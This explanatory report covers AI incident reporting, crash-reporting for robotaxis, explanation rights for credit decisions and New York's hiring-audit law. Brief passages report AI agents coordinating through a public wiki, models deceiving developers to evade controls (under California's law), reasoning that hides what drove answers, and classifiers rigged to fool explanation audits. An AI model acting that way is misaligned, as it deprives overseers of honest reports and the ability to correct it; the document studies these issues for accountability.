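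Under the AI Act, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. A bank meets the basic monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law, so the Act may add little to what the bank's supervisor already expects.

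The provider needs a post-market monitoring system. Eduverse reproduces the definition, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use to see whether it needs immediate corrective or preventive action. A recital quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* treats this monitoring as especially important for systems that continue to learn after sale, because the provider's original tests may no longer describe them. But the provider of a credit-scoring system can't monitor the accuracy of its scores unless the banks that use them report which borrowers defaulted.

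The logging and deployer duties apply to credit and recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. It is less clear when providers must start monitoring and reporting incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone that chapter of the Act. But the law firm Pinsent Masons counts monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed high-risk rules.

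The later date makes more sense in practice. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. The European Union has given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the credit and recruitment rules begin. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until those rules take effect.

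Under the exemption for systems already on the market, a private lender could use an old model for years without the logs or monitoring plan that a new one would need, even though an old model has had more time to drift.

### Which incidents companies must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Three hundred unjustified refusals caused by the faulty income form would not automatically qualify. Unlawful discrimination against women by a model could qualify, but the provider would have to recognise a probable breach of the law and report it to the authority that might punish the provider.

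Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay this duty. The voluntary Code of Practice specifies deadlines for meeting this requirement, and California and New York have set their own.

| Rule | First report due | Applies from |
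|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 for credit and hiring |
| Code of Practice, most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | Legal duty since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
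| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under both European regimes, a company can send an incomplete first report and add details later. After an incident with a high-risk system, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. For example, a lender that immediately retrained its model might fix the fault but also erase the evidence of what caused it.

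California's law covers only extreme events at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not cover thousands of unjustified loan refusals. The events it covers include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (a model's parameters) or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

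Most of these deadlines start to run when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that monitors its system badly will therefore face a later deadline, or none. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but an authority can more easily check that a monitoring plan exists than prove what the company should have noticed.

The EU AI Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted this when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one of the 2026 incidents with AI agents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

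OpenAI reported to the European Commission that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission confirmed in September that it had the report but would not say when it had arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

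The authorities for high-risk systems may not be ready to use reports either. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance and a reporting template, says incident reports should help detect risks early and allow quick action. That requires an authority to read the reports, but according to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities by June 2026.

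### Crash reports for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the most developed reporting system. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was active within the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control to the driver one second before it happened.

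The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days. It also dropped the requirement to report some less serious crashes, including those in which a car with driver assistance needed towing but nobody was hurt and no airbag opened. NHTSA said the change reduced unnecessary paperwork. Investigators can still start fairly soon after a crash, but with fewer minor crashes in the records, it is harder for them to spot a fault before it causes a serious one.

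A crash is much easier to regulate than a bad loan refusal. Police, hospitals, insurers and bystanders may know about the crash, so a company that doesn't report it risks being found out. The order uses signs that an outsider can check, such as a deployed airbag or a trip to hospital.

The reports still do not show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA warns that the figures do not account for distance driven, and that companies differ in how they learn of crashes. A car with a permanent data connection can notify its manufacturer automatically, while another manufacturer may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The company with better monitoring could therefore report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

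### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators but internet problems interfered, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud. The car had recorded what happened, so the failure was in what the company told regulators.

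In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so fines of that size were unlikely to change its decisions on their own.

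The Department of Motor Vehicles used a stronger power on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver in California, with immediate effect. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

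Suspending a company's permit gives it a reason to hand over evidence quickly, because it can't operate until it satisfies the authority. When the authority seeks a fine instead, it has to prove its case while the company continues operating. In the earlier example, a company gained €700,000 on average by breaking a rule and risking a fine. It would be much less likely to take that risk if it could lose all its income from the product within three weeks.

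Permits also have drawbacks. The authority must assess every operator in advance, and a mistaken suspension can badly harm a safe company. An authority may also hesitate to suspend a service that many people rely on. The AI Act requires no such permit for most high-risk systems, although authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. A bank needs a licence, but its supervisor is unlikely to close it over one faulty credit model.

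### Waymo and the school buses

A crash-reporting rule can miss traffic violations that don't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop sign and flashing red lights. In September 2025 somebody filmed a robotaxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, driving around such a bus in Atlanta. The crash-reporting order did not require a report because the car had not crashed. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing media coverage.

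School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. By late November, the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, some of them after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo's cars also record their surroundings in great detail, but a recording reveals a violation only if someone checks it for that behaviour, and the district was already checking its own footage for illegal passing.

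In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a software update, so one correction could reach the whole fleet without any car visiting a garage. The district reported further violations afterwards, so the buses' cameras served as an independent test of whether the repair worked. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

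The district also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The district couldn't force it to stop, because Texas law prevents local governments from regulating self-driving cars. At the time Texas had no state permit like California's, though a 2025 law has since introduced one.

### Reports that nobody files

Medicine shows how many incidents can go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reported side effects with the number found by other means. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Doctors submit many of these reports voluntarily and often can't be sure that a drug caused the symptom. The figure can't be applied to AI, but harm from automated decisions may also go unreported, because the person harmed may not know that software was involved.

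Compulsory reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports months after the crashes, when the reporting order at the time allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could spot the delay because each report gave the date of the crash, but a crash that Tesla never reported would have been much harder to find.

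Voluntary databases collect cases that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on news stories. These sources let it include both a chatbot's bad advice and a robotaxi crash. They also favour incidents that are dramatic, visible or linked to a famous company, so a loan refusal that gets no publicity is unlikely to appear.

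Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used this database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Harm may have increased by that much, but the count could also have risen because more people used AI or journalists paid more attention. For example, if 2,480 incidents happened in each year, a rise in the reported share from 6.0% to 9.4% would produce the same increase. Calculating the risk from the count requires knowing how many incidents go unreported and how often people use the systems.

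A single well-documented case is still useful because it proves that a failure can happen. A hospital that reads about biased cost predictions can test its own software for them, and a robotaxi company can add school buses to its test track.

NASA runs a confidential system that receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year from pilots, air-traffic controllers and others. To encourage reporting, the US aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could encourage a loan officer or engineer to report a near miss, while a company that hid a serious injury would still face punishment.

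## What explanation can a person get of a decision about them?

When a lender refuses someone a loan, that person could receive a notice, reasons or a way to contest the decision. A notice states that software made or influenced the decision. Reasons explain what in their case led to the refusal. A way to contest the decision lets them correct the data, argue their side or have a person decide again. A company can supply any of these without the others. For example, "We use automated systems to assess applications" is a notice without reasons. A letter that cites "low income" gives a reason but no way to dispute the income on file.

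People can appeal a decision much more effectively if they know the reasons for it. For example, a loan applicant who doesn't know that the lender recorded their income as 50,000 can't point out that it is actually 56,000.

Suppose the lender's model is a simple formula, with annual income in thousands:

risk = 0.30 − 0.004 × income + 0.02 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 50 and one missed payment gets a score of 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.12. The lender refuses the application because the score is above its limit of 0.10. There are two common ways to explain this refusal.

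### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give such an explanation without revealing its model. Here, either an income of 55 or a record with no missed payment would have brought the risk down to 0.10 and got the applicant the loan, so there are two correct explanations.

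In general, for a model f, an applicant's data x and a limit t, the task is to find the data x′ that minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t, where d measures how far x′ is from x. Someone at the lender has to choose d, which means deciding whether 5,000 of extra income is a larger or smaller change than one missed payment. That choice determines which explanation the applicant gets, so a lender could use it to steer explanations away from any factor it would rather not discuss.

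If the missed payment is a clerical error, the applicant learns from the explanation that correcting it would get them the loan. If the record is accurate, the applicant can't undo the missed payment and can act only on the answer about income.

Neither answer includes the lender's limit, which is a business choice. A lender with a limit of 0.15 would have approved the same application, so "your income was 5,000 too low" is true only because of the limit this lender chose. The explanation also doesn't guarantee approval if the applicant's income rises by 5,000. If retraining changes the 0.30 in the formula to 0.31, an applicant who comes back with an income of 55 will have an estimated risk of 0.11, and the lender will refuse again.

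### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a model's score among the facts that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

The method needs a baseline. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60 and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a risk of 0.07. The refused applicant's risk is 0.05 higher. Income accounts for 0.004 × (60 − 50) = 0.04 of that difference, and missed payments account for 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01.

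The general formula for the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of facts and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out fact i. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the facts in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. In other words, start with the average applicant, switch the facts to the real applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the estimate moves when fact i switches. Then average that movement over every possible order. The contributions always add up to the whole difference, here 0.05.

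By this measure, income matters four times as much as the missed payment, although removing the missed payment would be enough to get the loan. The two methods explain different things, and an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs the counterfactual.

The choice of baseline can also change which factor is the main reason. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people it narrowly approved, who have an average income of 52, an average of 0.4 missed payments and a risk of 0.10. Income then adds 0.008 to the applicant's risk and missed payments add 0.012. The missed payment is now the larger factor, even though the applicant, model and score are the same.

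### Why complex models are harder to explain

In the lender's formula, a missed payment always adds 0.02. In more complex models, the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.07 for the average applicant, 0.09 if only income is changed to the real applicant's value, 0.08 if only missed payments are, and 0.12 if both are. Income adds 0.02 if it is changed first and 0.04 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.03. That is a fair way to share out the score, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the applicant earns more. If this applicant's income rose to the average, the estimate would fall by 0.04, to 0.08.

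The amount of calculation also grows very fast with the number of facts. Thirty facts form more than a billion groups, and Monedo's loan records had 2,409 attributes. For many models the software has to sample groups, so its answer is an estimate. Mixing one person's values with another's can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may mean little.

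Finding a counterfactual requires a search, which can miss the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Monedo's attributes form about 2.9 million pairs, and each attribute can be changed by different amounts. An irregular model might approve an applicant with an income of 55 and refuse the same applicant with an income of 56. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their time with their employer, which may count against them.

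In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models simple enough to read, because any separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places. She disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for well-organised records such as credit files. A lender can test whether she is right in its own case by building both kinds of model and comparing them. But a lender that sells its scores has another reason to prefer a complex model, because competitors can copy a formula with two terms.

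### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest company could produce unfaithful ones. SHAP is a widely used program for calculating Shapley values, and LIME is a similar tool. Both feed a model many altered versions of a real case. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated on purpose, for example by race in a set of criminal-justice records, and added a detector that recognised the altered cases and gave them harmless answers. The tools then often failed to identify race as the main factor, although the classifier used it for every real person.

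The experiment proves that such deception is possible but does not measure how many companies practise it. A refused applicant has no chance of finding the detector, though an auditor who can read the code might.

Language models raise a different problem because they can write fluent reasons for their own outputs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

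Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The result is still a reason not to treat a hiring tool's written explanation as proof of why it rejected a candidate. Rerunning the application many times with one fact changed, such as the candidate's name, gives stronger evidence. The repetition is needed because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

### Whether explanations help people

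Most experiments have studied people who use a system's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had participants classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A bank should therefore not assume that showing a loan officer the system's reasons will help the officer catch wrong refusals.

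A refused applicant has the different task of judging the decision and responding to it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested several styles of explanation for imagined automated decisions, including loan refusals. The style affected participants' views of how just the decisions were mainly when they could compare several styles, but a real applicant normally sees only one.

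Applicants' sense of fairness is also a poor test of an explanation, since a persuasive letter can make a bad refusal seem just. A more useful test would be to count how many applicants found an error in their data or later got a loan by following the letter's advice.

### The €10 phone contract

In the EU, the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether that included the reasons for an individual result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

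A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score.

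An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency's explanation was inadequate. The agency supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, and CK had to sue the city. The court in that case noticed clear signs that the agency's information was false. The agency had sent CK information showing that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal listed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

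The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An explanation of some other calculation therefore doesn't meet the legal requirement. If the agency had reported one score to her and the refusal was based on another, it also had to explain how it had reached the second score.

The Court ruled that a company can't comply merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could understand neither. A complicated model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. It did not say which change a company must report when several would each have changed the result. A lender could mention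 an applicant's income and leave out a missed payment, and the applicant might never learn that the missed payment was worth disputing.

An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted CK to receive much more: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted the agency to release a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These disclosures would have exposed the agency's method and other people's data.

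The Court ruled that if a company claims the disputed material contains a trade secret or data about other people, it must hand that material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it a person such as CK may have. A country can't decide this in advance, so Austria could no longer apply its rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

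This stops a company from refusing to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret, but it depends on officials who have the time and skill to examine a scoring model. It can also be very slow. CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

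The GDPR right covers decisions that are automated in the sense of its Article 22, so a bank can avoid it if an officer genuinely makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even if an officer has the final say. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, an affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

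Article 86 will probably take effect for loan and job decisions in December 2027, when the high-risk rules for credit and recruitment begin. A lender that keeps using an older system could argue that its exemption from those rules also covers the duty to explain decisions.

The AI Act's penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation are less clear than the GDPR's. The Act's original list of duties with a fixed maximum fine left out Article 86, so the penalty depends mainly on national law. Under the GDPR, a company that fails to respect people's right to this information can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

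### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner, the BlnBDI, fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain its automated rejection of a credit card application, as BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) reports. The customer doubted the result because they had a good credit score and a high regular income, but the bank gave only general information about its scoring. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify such decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

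Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, imposed a larger fine of €492,000 for a similar failure. Its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that a financial company's software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and that the company did not answer adequately when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which would have been considerably higher if the company had not cooperated and worked to improve its procedure.

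These cases meet the conditions for enforcement unusually well. The company has the duty to explain, and the customer holds the best evidence, which is the request and the unsatisfactory reply. The authority can prove a breach without deciding whether the customer should have had the card. But a company can therefore comply by clearly explaining a bad decision, and neither authority said that anyone got a credit card as a result of the fine.

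Both cases involved customers with good credit, who had reason to be suspicious of a refusal. An applicant with an ordinary record may accept the refusal without asking for an explanation, and then an authority has no reply to examine. The Hamburg fine was also unusually large, making up almost two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in data protection fines that the authority had imposed that year by the end of September.

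### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a complex model made the decision, but the lender doesn't have to disclose which.

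The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires lenders to give the real reasons, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that uses a scoring system may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those at or just above the passing score.

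Under one of the two baselines from the Shapley example, the lender's letter would put income first, and under the other it would put the missed payment first. Both letters would be lawful and true, but they could lead the applicant to do different things.

The two laws give applicants little help in contesting a refusal. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it. Neither law entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

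### California and Colorado

California and Colorado are adding their own rights from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's new regulations on automated decisions with Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado's law also covers insurance and essential government services.

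| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organisations of any size, including non-profits |
| Which decisions | Those the software makes without human involvement | Those the software's output materially influences |
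| Notice beforehand | How the software works, and the rights to opt out and to get information | That the organisation uses such software, which a prominent public notice can say |
| Information about the decision | On request, how the software processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | Within 30 days of a refusal, a plain account of the decision, the software's role and the person's rights |
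| Ways to contest | An opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions | Correction of wrong facts, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

California's narrower scope gives businesses an incentive to add a human reviewer. The rules do not apply if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The applicant then has no right to an explanation under these rules, even if the reviewer agrees with the software almost every time. The regulations cover lending, but many loan applications will probably fall outside them because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy.

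Colorado's law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes a shift from managing risk and discrimination to giving individuals notice and recourse. Applicants can correct facts but not predictions or scores. If the refused applicant proves an income of 56, the lender has to correct the record, and its formula then gives a risk of 0.096, which is under the limit. An applicant whose facts are right can't demand that the lender correct the 0.12, even if it is a bad estimate.

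That applicant can ask for human review. The law requires the reviewer to have training and authority, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the right to review, since a lender could say that reviewing small loans costs too much. Under the rules the state adopted on 19 November 2026, a company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

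Colorado's statute requires a description of the decision and of the software's role, but doesn't expressly require reasons. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the state's first draft of the rules called for the principal reasons and rejected generic references to "internal policies", much as Regulation B does. The state revised that draft before adopting the rules. A lender doesn't need to send a second notice if its federal credit notice also satisfies Colorado's law.

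Colorado law protects trade secrets more strongly than the Court of Justice does. A company may withhold them as long as it tells the applicant that it is withholding information. No judge or regulator automatically reviews the disputed material, so the applicant has no easy way to find out whether it is really a trade secret.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Each violation carries a fine of up to $20,000, so the total could be large if a court counted every inadequate letter separately. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. A lender caught for the first time could therefore rewrite its letters and pay nothing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

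The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define those terms. The Chamber wanted a grace period, or at least twelve months after the final rules before the duties began. Its complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, given how close to January the state finished the rules. But the statement also suggests that an ordinary vague letter to a refused applicant will attract little attention at first.

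Enforcement may not start in January, because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the company has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

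## Do public disclosure and outside audits change behaviour?

Public disclosure gives people facts about a whole system, whereas an explanation gives one refused applicant the reasons for one decision. The people who see those facts may have more power than the applicant. Customers can switch to a competitor, journalists can compare companies, lawyers can sue and regulators can open an investigation. A company that expects such a reaction has a reason to fix its system before publishing. An outside auditor gives people a reason to believe the published facts.

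Disclosure works only if somebody finds the facts, understands them and can act on them. Companies must also measure in the same way so that people can compare them, and the reaction has to cost a company more than fixing the problem would. Job applicants can do little on their own, because someone who reads that an employer's software favours other people usually still needs the job. Most of the pressure has to come from journalists, courts and regulators.

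### A public test of facial analysis

Public disclosure seems to have changed companies' behaviour in at least one case. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

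Nobody had run this test on Amazon and Kairos before, so they may have improved too. The three named companies may also have worked hardest on the kind of photograph they knew researchers would use. Still, improvements of that size soon after bad publicity are hard to attribute to chance.

Anyone could buy access to the programs and send them photographs, so the researchers did not need the companies' cooperation. Hiring software is harder to test from outside, since only the employer knows who applied, how the software scored them and who went on to an interview. New York City therefore ordered employers to commission audits and publish the results.

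### What Local Law 144 requires

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls New York City's Local Law 144 the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

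An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates in New York at least ten business days before it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must name the qualifications the tool assesses and tell candidates that they can request another selection process or an accommodation.

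The employer hires the auditor. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the employer.

The law firm Fisher Phillips puts the penalty at $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and the total has no cap. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could therefore owe up to $546,500. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would pay for one when it thought the chance of that maximum penalty was above about 3.7%.

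### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 25% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625.

American regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. If 8 of 20 applicants from one group advance and 6 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but a difference of two people can easily arise by chance.

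Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the city has confirmed that employers don't have to act on a poor result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool. It may then be sued under separate anti-discrimination laws, and the published figure could help the person suing. This risk gives the law some force, but it also gives an employer with a bad result a reason not to publish it.

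### How a biased tool can pass

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

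The ratios are less informative than they look, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation, and 83% of the audits included such applicants. Suppose 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group advance, compared with 45% of the most successful group, so the reported ratio is 0.89. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race and all belonged to the first group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150, if none of them advanced, to 90/150, if they all did. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

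Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that up to 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

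Pooling data from different jobs can also hide bias, and the law lets auditors do this, even across several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, the tool favours group A for both jobs.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office jobs | 80 of 400 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
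| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 172 of 500 (34.4%) | 0.81 |

The combined figure passes the four-fifths rule and makes the tool look slightly biased against group A. This happens because most of group B applied for the warehouse jobs, where the tool advanced far more people. Auditors can avoid this by reporting each job separately, but Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

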